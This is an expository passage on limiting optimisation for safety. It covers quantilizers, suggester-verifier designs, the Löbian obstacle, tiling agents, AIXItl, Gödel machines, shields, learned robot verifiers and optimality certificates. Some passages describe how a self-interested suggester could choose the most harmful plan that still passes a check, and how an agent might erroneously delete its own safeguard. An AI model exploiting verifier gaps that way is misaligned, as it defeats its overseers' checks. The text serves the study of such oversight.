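Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most one time in ten thousand. The proof requires no assumption about the evaluator, so the limit holds even if the evaluator rates the worst options highest.

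A quantilizer also has the highest average estimate of any method with this guarantee. The guarantee must hold for every possible pattern of harm, including those where only one option is harmful, so the method can make no option more than 1/q times as likely as in B. Within that cap, the average estimate is highest when the options with the top estimates are made 1/q times as likely as in B, which is what a quantilizer does. Zhu and Mineiro measure smooth regret by comparing a learning agent with a distribution of the same kind.

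Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, which helps explain why moderate amounts of search are often safe. An option can win only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Drawing 100 answers therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, compared with drawing one. But the guarantee weakens as n increases, and with enough draws it no longer gives any protection.

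A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than quantilization does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a one-in-a-million disaster at most 100 times as likely, and its KL divergence from its base distribution is log 100, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of that disaster to about 38 per cent, because a limit on KL divergence allows a large increase for one rare option if the others change little.

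The last column of the earlier table shows that q should balance finding better ordinary options against avoiding traps. In that column, one option in 1,000 is a trap worth −10 that the evaluator rates above all the ordinary options. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks a trap 1 per cent of the time, and its choice is worth about 1.6 on average. With q = 0.01, it picks one 10 per cent of the time, and the average is about 1.4. With q = 0.001, the top fraction contains only traps, so the average is −10. The designer has to choose q without knowing how common the traps are.

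### Where the guarantee fails

The limit applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Sampling the same number of choices from the base distribution would have given a chance of about 1 per cent.

A quantilizer can increase risk more when it makes a series of choices that build on one another. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100 under the base distribution. The base distribution produces all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step could make the disaster certain if the evaluator ranked each of these actions highest. Over T steps, the disaster can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with 1/q times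 for a single choice.

The designer can restore the original limit by applying the quantilizer once to whole sequences of actions. But good long plans may be very rare in the base distribution. In the earlier example of 60 yes-or-no decisions, a random plan in the top 5 per cent might get only 36 of them right.

A poor base distribution can make a quantilizer useless. The limit on each option's probability applies to good options as well as bad ones. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most one time in ten thousand. The base distribution may also be too dangerous. If it leads to disaster one time in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives no guarantee against disaster.

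The proof also assumes that an option does the same harm whoever chooses it. Suppose a clerk occasionally pays an invoice without checking it, and this rarely matters because few invoices are false. If a quantilizer copies the clerk's habits but favours quick payments, fraudsters may notice and send more false invoices. Paying without checking then does more harm than it did when the clerk chose it, so a limit on harm calculated from the clerk's record no longer holds.

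## Acting only on proposals that pass a check

A quantilizer limits how often an agent with a faulty evaluator does harm, but it does not examine the particular option it draws. A stricter agent refuses to act on any option that lacks proof of its quality. In a suggester-verifier design, a component called the suggester searches for an action by any method and submits it with a proof. A much simpler component, the verifier, checks the proof. If a is the proposed action and d is the default action, which the agent takes when no proposal passes, the rule is

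take a if the proof establishes that EU(a) ≥ EU(d); otherwise take d

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent of this kind in 2014. Even if the suggester is a huge trained network that no one understands, the designer has to trust only the verifier, which can be short enough to read line by line.

### What a passing proposal guarantees

Suppose the agent has a budget of 10 and by default funds projects A and B, which are worth 17 together. The suggester proposes B and C instead, with a proof made up of two sums showing that they cost 10 and are worth 18. The verifier repeats the sums and accepts the proposal. With sixty projects there are more than 10¹⁸ possible sets, but the verifier would have to add at most sixty costs and sixty values. The work of checking depends on the length of the proof and not on the number of options, so the design suits option sets too large to list.

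The guarantee is the same whether the suggester searched systematically, copied someone or guessed. More search can make the choice worse when the evaluator is faulty, but a sound proof checker rejects every faulty proof, however many the suggester submits. If the checker has a bug, a strong search may find a faulty proof that passes, which is another reason to keep the checker simple.

A proposal can pass without being the best one. If the default is to fund nothing, all nine affordable sets of one or two projects pass, including D alone, which is worth 4. A better default excludes more poor options, but to show that an option is the best, the agent needs a proof about all the others.

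The proof also depends on a model of the world. If project C really costs 7, B and C together cost 11, and the agent can't afford them. The proof's arithmetic is still valid, but it uses the wrong cost for C. A robot's proof would need premises about motors, floors and people, and the verifier cannot check whether those premises are true.

The suggester can also still choose among the proposals that would pass, so the check protects only what its criterion covers. Suppose a thousand plans would pass, and they differ in how much they pollute a river, which the objective leaves out. A suggester with its own aims could submit the most polluting plan every time. Picking at random among the submitted plans would not prevent this, because the suggester decides which plans to submit.

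### Reasoning about an agent whose actions nobody can predict

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents whose action criterion refers to a goal G instead of a default action. Such an agent works with a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference, and it obeys the rule

take b only if T proves (b → G)

where the arrow means "if the agent takes b, then G comes about". Any action that achieves G will do, so the agent satisfices in Simon's sense and never has to compare one successful action with another.

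Someone who reads such an agent's code can see that it never acts without a proof. If T proves only true statements, the reader can conclude that any action the agent takes will achieve G. The reader still can't tell which action the agent will take, or whether it will find a proof at all. The reader can draw this conclusion only because the designer built the program around the check, since by Rice's theorem no method can settle such questions about behaviour for every possible program.

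Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the underlying idea the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025), a theory of trust has to allow for an agent that can't predict another agent's actions, so its trust must rest on general properties of the other agent's decisions. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict a stronger player's every move could play just as well by making those moves. A weaker player can't, but can still be confident that the stronger one will win.

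### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its equal

The principle becomes important when an agent considers building a more capable successor or rewriting itself. Building a successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof that doing so will achieve G. Suppose the successor would use the same criterion and the same system T, but would find proofs much faster. The parent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b achieves G. The parent still has to infer that b achieves G from the fact that T proves it.

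Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, blocks this step. Write □P for "T proves P". If T includes basic arithmetic and proves the statement □P → P, then T already proves P. The argument runs as follows:

1. By a technique of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".
2. If T proves L, it can also verify that it does, and from these two facts it can derive P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
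3. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it also proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L, and so it also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

For example, P could be "0 = 1". A system that could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

For the parent, P is "b achieves G". The parent can trust the successor's proof about b only if T already proves that b achieves G, so it needs a separate proof for every action the successor might take. It would then have to do the work it wanted a successor to do, and do it in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

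The obstacle arises when the successor may act on any proof in T, but not when its check is narrow enough. For example, if the successor only adds up the costs and values of projects, the parent can prove that the addition is correct and so can trust the successor with 10¹⁸ sets.

A parent can also trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose each system in a series contains the one before it, plus an axiom that the earlier system's proofs are reliable. An agent that starts with the tenth extension can approve a successor that uses the ninth, which can approve one that uses the eighth, and so on. The extensions run out after ten generations, so this method only postpones the problem.

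An agent that simply trusts its successors' proofs can also go wrong. Suppose G requires someone to press a button at some time, and the agent can press it now or leave it to its next version. The next version will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button, so the present version concludes that somebody will, and it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Like the owner of the EverBetter Wine, the agent waits forever, but here it can prove at every step that G will be met.

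### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and his co-authors built on this. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. The agents they study maximise expected utility, rather than needing a proof that an action achieves a goal.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails it gives the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars, so an agent that would refuse after seeing heads has a reason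 to rewrite itself before the toss. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself, so in effect it has the power of commitment that Eve lacked in the Garden.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single maximisation. Demski and colleagues prove that if this agent can affect its utility only through its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any policy that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without one. They find the result unsatisfying because no capable agent could compute its whole policy at once.

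In the more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which can lead to poor coordination between its choices. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, and gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability 0.8, it expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 dollars from red and 0.2 × 10 = 2 dollars from green, so it picks red.

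Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's best separate choices fit together. They also allow each self-modification to fix only one response, to one other situation. With these assumptions they argue in four steps that rewriting brings no advantage:

1. Rewriting is worth the same as pretending to rewrite while already being disposed to give the new response.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response later.
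3. That combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, combined with whatever response the agent's own maximisation will select.
4. The agent knows that it will in fact choose its response by maximisation, so this is worth the same as the best ordinary action now.

The third step depends on an assumption Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent need not know which response it will choose, but it must rate that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew. Suppose it has found a response worth 10 but expects its later choice to be worth only 9 because it might miscalculate. It can then gain 1 by fixing the response in advance. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

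A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces exact knowledge with an error ε. If the agent underestimates its future choice by at most ε and the other assumptions hold, then

value of modifying itself ≤ value of the best ordinary action + ε

In the example, ε is 1, exactly what the agent gains by fixing its response. The manuscript then uses the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues to let the agent learn from repeated decisions, and argues that the average error shrinks to zero. This requires the agent's estimates to match its actual rewards in the long run. The main version also assumes, among other things, that an agent's action in one situation is no evidence about its action in the other. One way to drop this assumption is to make the agent explore.

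If these proofs hold, they remove much of what was unrealistic in the assumption, but an average error that tends to zero is weak protection against a permanent change. An agent that makes an error of 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has an average error of only 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, yet it never stops making errors, and one of them could lead it to permanently delete a safeguard. Demski and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent cannot learn how good permanent modifications are, because it cannot see all their consequences in a finite time.

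Under both results, an agent may also modify itself if it considers modifying itself and staying unchanged equally good.

### AIXItl and claims that cannot be too high

An agent with a lot of computing power could check whole programs. Marcus Hutter developed this idea from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can calculate this action exactly, and the approximations converge extremely slowly.

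Hutter's AIXItl is a version that a computer could run in principle. Its name refers to two limits, t on the computing time of each candidate program per decision and l on its length in bits. Every candidate proposes an action and claims a value w, an estimate of the reward to expect from following that program. If AIXItl simply followed the highest claim, the most boastful program would win. It therefore considers only programs with a proof that they never claim too much:

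w ≤ V, in every situation the program could meet

Here V is the expected reward that AIXI's weights give to following the program. Hutter proposed this condition in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his later account, describes it, the agent works as follows:

1. It writes out every string of bits up to a fixed proof length and keeps those that prove, for some program, that its claims are never too high.
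2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. Before each action it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. A program that has not finished by then gets a claim of 0.
4. It takes the action that the program with the highest claim proposes, observes the result and returns to step 3.

The proofs prevent a program from winning because its value was overestimated, as usually happens in the optimiser's curse. But a better program can still lose to a worse one if its claimed value is too low. For example, AIXItl will choose a program worth 0.7 with a claimed value of 0.7 over a program worth 0.9 for which a claim of only 0.6 can be justified.

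Hutter's optimality theorem also compares what programs claim, not the rewards they receive. AIXItl always claims at least as much as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof that its claims are never too high. Hutter discusses several reasons why a good program might not help. It may be unable to justify its actions in time, or there may be no short proof that its claims are never too high, even if this is true. A program may also be bad at continuing a strategy that another program began, much as it is hard to take over someone else's game of chess.

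The method needs too much computation for practical use. Each decision takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t, and limiting programs to 100 bits, or less than 13 bytes, still allows about 10³⁰ of them. Preparing the list of proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. A proof length of 1,000 bits gives about 10³⁰¹ strings to check. Hutter accepted that a direct implementation could at best handle toy environments. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues needs much less computation because it tests promises against their record, but it has to accept some false promises before it can start rejecting them.

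### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied a similar criterion to changes in an agent's own program. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for choosing actions and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and what it knows about the environment. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

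utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching for better rewrites. If a rewrite would raise utility by 10 but waiting for a better one would raise it by 12, the machine cannot prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber therefore describes each rewrite as globally optimal. This optimality is relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial proof-search method, so it does not mean the machine has compared every possible program.

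Searching through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's machine instead tries short programs that generate proofs, since a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. In the type of search he adapts, each extra bit in a program halves its share of the computing time, so a 40-bit program that needs one second on its own may take about 35,000 years to finish. The machine can speed up its own search, but only after it has found a proof that the change is useful.

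Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, whether because the axioms are too weak or because time runs out. The Löbian obstacle seems to add another limit. Suppose a rewrite would install a faster proof searcher with the same axioms. To prove the rewrite useful, the machine may have to show that the new searcher will accept only real improvements, and it can't do this by proving its own axioms reliable.

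The criterion also applies only to rewrites. Until the machine finds its first proof, its initial program chooses actions without any check, so a robot with this design could drive off a cliff while still searching for that proof.

### Shields

Engineers can check every action if they check for a narrower property than expected utility. A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2017. The shield either gives the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

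Suppose an agent controls the valve of a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. A check that covered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 98 litres, after which nothing could prevent an overflow. A shield lets the agent open it only at 94 litres or less, since 94 + 3 × 2 = 100.

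The designer can find this limit by working backwards, as in dynamic programming. The designer first marks every state in which the tank has overflowed, then marks every state from which some sequence of inflows leads to a marked state whatever the agent does. The designer repeats this second step until no new states can be marked. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked state, and the agent can choose any other action. The shield also protects the tank during training, when the agent still knows little.

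The shield's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres a second, more than the model assumes, opening the valve at 94 litres may bring the level to 103. The curse of dimensionality applies here too, because each extra fact the model has to track multiplies the number of states. A shield therefore works best for a rule that depends on a few measurable quantities. Nobody knows how to write a complete rule of this kind for a household robot that must not break anything valuable.

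### Learned verifiers for robots

When nobody can state the rule precisely, engineers can train a verifier on examples. Several robot control systems from 2026 do this. In *DiVeR* (2026), a trained policy proposes several short sequences of movements, a learned verifier scores each one, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a similar system whose verifier can be either a trained model or a set of geometric constraints. Engineers can swap one for the other without retraining the policy.

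Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, tested a learned verifier on simulated household tasks, such as finding a piece of sports equipment and putting it on a counter. Their system, VEGAS, makes each decision in three steps:

1. A policy based on a model that processes images and text proposes 16 actions, each with written reasoning.
2. The verifier assesses each action five times. Each assessment consists of written reasoning and a verdict of yes or no.
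3. The agent takes the action with the highest share of yes verdicts.

The available training examples were all successful attempts, so Singhi and colleagues had a language model invent realistic mistakes, such as trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it, and explain what was wrong with each. They tested the system on two sets of tasks that differed from the training tasks, for example in their wording or in the number of objects to move. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

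| | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 65 | 44 |
| With an untrained verifier | 64 | 44 |
| With the trained verifier | 71 | 49 |

The policy and both verifiers started from the same model with 3 billion parameters, so the gain came from training the verifier. Singhi and colleagues found that a majority vote among proposed actions gained less than VEGAS from the same number of calls to the model. With VEGAS, the success rate rose from 25 to 34 per cent on LangR tasks with several objects, but fell from 48 to 41 per cent on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance. The small verifier also raised the success rate of a policy with 72 billion parameters from 30 to 38 per cent on EB-ALFRED.

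A verifier can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes. Singhi and colleagues had another language model judge whether the proposals included a correct action. It found one 68 per cent of the time with two proposals and 89 per cent of the time with ten. Checking is fairly quick because the computer can run the assessments in parallel. Producing one unchecked action took 3 seconds. Producing 16 proposals and assessing each five times took 8 seconds, although it needed 96 calls to the models.

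VEGAS has a suggester and a verifier but gives no guarantee like that of a proof. The verifier is a trained evaluator, so it can approve a harmful action, and more proposals give it more chances to do so. The system also has no default action, so the agent carries out one of the 16 proposals even if the verifier rejects all of them every time. A designer could make the robot stop and ask for help when no action reached a certain score, but this would lower the success rate whenever the verifier rejected good actions.

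Singhi and colleagues also trained a verifier that received no images. It did as well as the original on LangR and only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED, at 47.5 per cent. They suggest that it could rely on the policy's written reasoning, which describes the scene. Checking without images takes less computation, but the check is less independent of the policy, because the verifier has little chance of noticing that the policy has mistaken a sponge for a ball.

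## Proving that no better option exists

A proof that B and C are the best set has to cover every option, including those nobody has looked at, so the two sums that let B and C pass the verifier are not enough. Mathematicians have nevertheless found proofs of optimality for problems with far more options than anyone could list.

### Claims about one option and claims about all of them

Every yes answer to a question in NP has evidence, called a certificate, that anyone can check quickly. The set of B and C is a certificate that some affordable set is worth at least 18. But no single set can prove that every affordable set is worth at most 18, although an affordable set worth 19 would disprove it.

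A question belongs to the class coNP if every no answer has a certificate. "Is there an affordable set worth more than 18?" is in NP, and "Is every affordable set worth at most 18?" is in coNP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* expresses the difference with two logical symbols, ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every":

NP: the answer is yes if and only if ∃y R(x, y)

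coNP: the answer is yes if and only if ∀y R(x, y)

Here x is the problem, y runs over candidates of limited length, and R is a condition that a computer can check fast.

Much of the work on proving optimality concerns the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every point on a list once and returns to the start. Deciding whether a given tour can be beaten by a shorter one is among the hardest problems in NP, and deciding whether it is the shortest is among the hardest in coNP. Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved this in 1977, and *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014) gives another proof.

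De Biasi starts with a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and adds a spare variable that can make the formula true by itself. He constructs a map of n points whose short tours correspond to ways of making the formula true. Setting the spare variable to true gives an easy tour of length n + 1, with one link of length 2 and the rest of length 1. A tour of length n exists if and only if the formula can be true without the spare variable. If the original formula has 60 variables, a proof that the easy tour is the shortest would also prove that none of the 2⁶⁰ ways of setting them makes the formula true.

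If every shortest tour had a short certificate, so would every true claim in coNP, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Nobody has ruled this out, but most complexity theorists doubt it. One reason comes from a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, in which Verifier tries to show that a claim is true and Falsifier that it is false. Verifier makes the only move for an NP claim, by naming an option, and Falsifier makes the only move for a coNP claim. More complicated claims need both players to move in turn.

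If the two classes were the same, Verifier could always replace Falsifier's last move with a certificate. Repeating this would reduce a game with any fixed number of moves to a single move by Verifier. Complexity theorists expect longer games to be harder to analyse, as they seem to be in chess, so they expect the classes to differ. If the classes do differ, some problems lack short certificates of optimality, but a particular problem may still have them.

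### Branch and bound

An agent can often prove that an option is best by solving an easier problem. Suppose it could fund fractions of projects. It could still choose any of the sets it had before, so the best value could not be lower. To find the best combination, it would fund projects in order of value per unit of cost. It would fund all of A and spend its remaining 5 on five-sixths of C, for a total value of 10 + (5/6) × 11 = 19.17. Every set of whole projects has a whole-number value, so no affordable set is worth more than 19.

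This bound leaves open whether some set is worth 19. To find out, the agent divides the sets into two groups:

- If it funds A, it has 5 left and C no longer fits. The best it can do with fractions is to add all of B and a third of D, for 10 + 7 + 1.33 = 18.33. No set of whole projects in this group is worth more than 18.
- If it does not fund A, C and B use the whole budget and are worth 18. No combination in this group is worth more, even with fractions.

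B and C is therefore a best set, and the agent has proved this with three bounds.

This method is called branch and bound. The agent records the best option it has found and calculates an upper bound on the value of the options in each group. If a group's bound is no higher than the best option's value, the agent discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group and calculates new bounds. Stahlberg and Byrne used the same idea when they abandoned every partial translation whose score had fallen below that of a complete one.

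Finding a good option early makes the proof shorter. If the agent had found only A and B, worth 17, it could not yet discard the group with A, whose bound is 18. Weak bounds make the proof longer, and in the worst case the agent keeps splitting groups until each contains a single option, which amounts to exhaustive maximisation.

### Prices that prove a bound

Someone who checks the bound of 19.17 does not have to solve the fractional problem again. Suppose each unit of the budget has a price y. A project's surplus is its value minus the price of the budget it uses. Then, for every affordable set,

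value ≤ 10y + Σ max(0, value of project − y × cost of project)

where the sum runs over all four projects. The inequality holds because a set's value equals the price of the budget it uses plus the surpluses of its projects. The set uses at most 10 units, and its surpluses cannot add up to more than all the positive ones.

Any price of zero or more gives a valid bound. At a price of 2, no project has a positive surplus, and the bound is 20. At 11/6, or about 1.83, A has a surplus of 0.83, and the bound is 18.33 + 0.83, or about 19.17. This is the lowest bound any price gives, and it equals the best value with fractions. Finding the best price is the dual of the fractional problem. A theorem of linear programming, the mathematics of such problems, guarantees that the lowest bound equals the best fractional value.

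A certificate that funding B and C is best therefore consists of that set, the split into sets with and without project A, and a price for each group. With A funded, a price of 4/3 per unit for the remaining 5 units gives the bound of 18.33. Without A, a price of 1.75 per unit for all 10 units gives the bound of 18. A badly chosen price can make a bound too weak to be useful but cannot make it false, so the checker need not trust whoever supplied the prices.

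### Stopping with a known gap

An agent can use a bound even if it stops before completing the proof. Suppose it has found A and B, worth 17, and has calculated only the first bound of 19. It then knows that 17 is at most 2 below the best value and at least 89 per cent of it. The difference between the bound and the value of the best option found is called the optimality gap. An approximation ratio has to hold for every instance of a problem, but the agent calculates the gap for the instance it faces, so the gap can be much smaller than the ratio suggests.

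The gap is also the most that further search can gain. If the gap is 2 and finishing the search would reduce the agent's payoff by more than 2, the agent should stop. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the best option found may be poor or the bound may be loose.

The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a large example, with 1,904,711 towns and other populated places around the world. The best known tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long. A lower bound from 2007 proves that it is at most 0.0471 per cent, or about 3,500 kilometres, longer than the shortest tour, but nobody has proved that it is the shortest.

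### The largest tours with a proof

A proof that no shorter travelling-salesman tour exists needs a lower bound on length. The fractional version gives each link between two points a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains two rules that every tour satisfies. The numbers on the links at any point add up to 2, since the tour arrives once and leaves once. The numbers on the links between any group of points and the remaining points add up to at least 2. Without the second rule, two separate loops could count as a tour.

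The length of the shortest fractional solution is a lower bound on the length of any tour. If that solution is not a real tour, the cutting-plane method adds a constraint that every tour satisfies but this solution violates, then solves the problem again. When further constraints raise the bound too slowly, the program splits the tours into groups, for example those that use a certain link and those that don't.

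In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used this approach for 49 US cities, and their proof was short enough to check by hand. The table shows five much larger tours between places on road maps. A CPU year is one processor core running for a year. The totals are rough estimates.

| Tour | Points | Year solved | Groups in the search | CPU years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
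| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
| Japanese convenience stores | 40,426 | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

The Korean tour takes just over 178 days to walk. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. The team spent longer improving the bounds this time and compared 16 ways of splitting each group before choosing one. The search was much smaller than before, but the team could not tell whether the new strategy was better or they had been lucky with this example.

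Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, found the best Korean tour the day after he received the data, but the team needed about two more months to prove that no tour was shorter. For the Japanese stores, the University of Waterloo reports that Helsgaun found the best tour in sixteen hours and that the proof took another nine weeks.

A tour even larger than the Korean one links 85,900 points in a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, last updated in 2022, lists it as the largest solved instance. Finding the proof took more than 136 CPU years in 2005 and 2006. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes a certificate that others can check. Like the certificate for the four projects, it contains the proposed option, the tree of splits and a set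 of prices for each final group. Here the prices are attached to the rules that tours must obey.

The tour is 142,382,641 units long. Before any splitting, the rules and prices already prove that no tour is shorter than about 142,381,678. After the splits, the lower bound for every final group is above 142,382,640. All tour lengths are whole numbers, so no shorter tour exists.

The certificate takes up 32.2 megabytes, and a program of 6,646 lines checked it in about 569 hours (24 days). The program spent nearly all that time confirming that every tour obeys 826 unusual rules, and only 70 seconds on the bounds for the final groups. Linear-programming software helped find the proof but can make rounding errors, so the checking program does not use it. The program adjusts the supplied prices where necessary and recalculates the bounds with arithmetic that avoids those errors. Users who trust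 the checking program therefore don't have to trust the 136 years of computation.

### What a proof of optimality needs

These proofs use a structure that other problems may lack. The rule about groups of points has a version for nearly every possible group, so 85,900 points give more than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ versions. The certificate uses only 2,027 of them, along with about 16,000 rules of other kinds. *The Dantzig-Fulkerson-Johnson TSP formulation is easy to solve for few subtour constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2024) describes a simple method that starts without the group rules and adds them only when an answer breaks them. The method works very well in practice, possibly because a proof of optimality needs relatively few of these rules.

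A proof also needs an exactly stated objective. For the Korean tour, the objective was the total walking time, calculated from a table with about 3.4 billion entries, one for each pair of bars. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Data*, the table gives the same time in both directions. No tour is even one second faster by this table, but a person who walks more slowly uphill might find a quicker one.

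Such errors, even of a few seconds, could mean that the tour is not exactly the shortest, but a claim that it is close to the shortest can still hold. If every time in the table is within 1 per cent of the true time, the tour takes at most 1.01/0.99 times as long as the true best, or about 2 per cent longer.

Either kind of proof is rarely possible when the options are open-ended. A company planning its next year has no complete description of what it could do, so it can't construct an easier problem that includes every option. It also can't state exactly how much each result would be worth. Pollock's argument further implies that if the company can always improve a plan by adding steps towards another goal, no plan is the best.

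An agent can still prove that no better option exists if its objective has a known upper bound and an option reaches it. In chess, for example, no outcome is better than a forced mate. If utility cannot exceed 1 and the agent can prove that a plan has an expected utility of 0.97, no other plan can be more than 0.03 better. But the proof of 0.97 depends on a model of the world, and the best achievable value is often far below the upper bound, so the bound can't show that even the best plan is close to optimal.

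### Verification by challenge

An agent without a useful bound can invite others to find a better option. If someone proposes an affordable set worth 18, the agent can refute the claim that A and B are the best set by adding up the new set's cost and value. If nobody finds a better set, how strongly that supports the claim depends on how likely the challengers were to find one if it existed.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a better option exists. If a challenger who would find it 90 per cent of the time fails to do so, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If the challenger would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. Further failures add little evidence if every challenger searches the same way. A challenger who benefits from the current choice may also keep a better option secret.

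A tour can hold the record for years without being the shortest possible. According to the University of Waterloo, the best tour known in 1991 for the 85,900 points held the record for nearly five years, although it was 0.09 per cent longer than the optimum. In the World TSP, Helsgaun's record from February 2021 lasted until October 2025, when Yuichi Nagata found a tour 44 metres shorter.

A stronger challenger can quickly refute a claim that has stood for years. HuffPost Greece's *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* (2026) describes a conjecture about transport networks that had been open for about 30 years. Dmitry Rybin, a co-founder of Autokernel, had worked on it for many weeks. In July 2026, he reported that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro had found a counterexample after four short prompts and about five and a half hours of work.

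In the game between Verifier and Falsifier, a claim of optimality is true only if Falsifier would lose even with perfect play. A failed challenge in practice shows only that one particular challenger lost. Helsgaun repeatedly failed to improve on his own Korean tour. This was fairly strong evidence that the tour was the shortest, because his earlier tours had often turned out to be optimal or very close to it, but it was not proof.

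### Interactive proofs

A checker can get much stronger evidence by asking questions that a dishonest prover could answer only by luck. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives an example with a powerful but untrustworthy wizard, Merlin, and a sceptical king, Arthur. Merlin claims that two networks of 10,000 points are really different, which means that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The number of relabellings has more than 35,000 digits, so Arthur cannot check them all. Instead they repeat three steps:

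1. Arthur secretly picks one of the two networks at random and scrambles its labels.
2. He shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin tells him which network he started with.

If the networks are different, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, the scrambled network contains no clue to which one Arthur picked, so Merlin is right only half the time. His chance of answering correctly in all k rounds is then 1/2ᵏ, or about one in a million after 20 rounds. Arthur knows this chance without having to estimate how good he is at finding a relabelling, but he must be sure that Merlin cannot see which network he picked.

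Every true claim in coNP has an interactive proof, including the claim that no shorter tour exists. The claim is first restated as "the number of better options is zero", with that number written as a sum over all settings of some yes-or-no variables. Merlin gives a short formula for how the sum depends on the first variable. Arthur checks that the formula gives the claimed total, replaces the variable with a random number and asks about the next one. If the original claim is false, Merlin almost certainly has to keep giving false formulas until no variables remain and Arthur can check the last value himself. With 60 variables they need 60 rounds, although the sum has more than 10¹⁸ terms.

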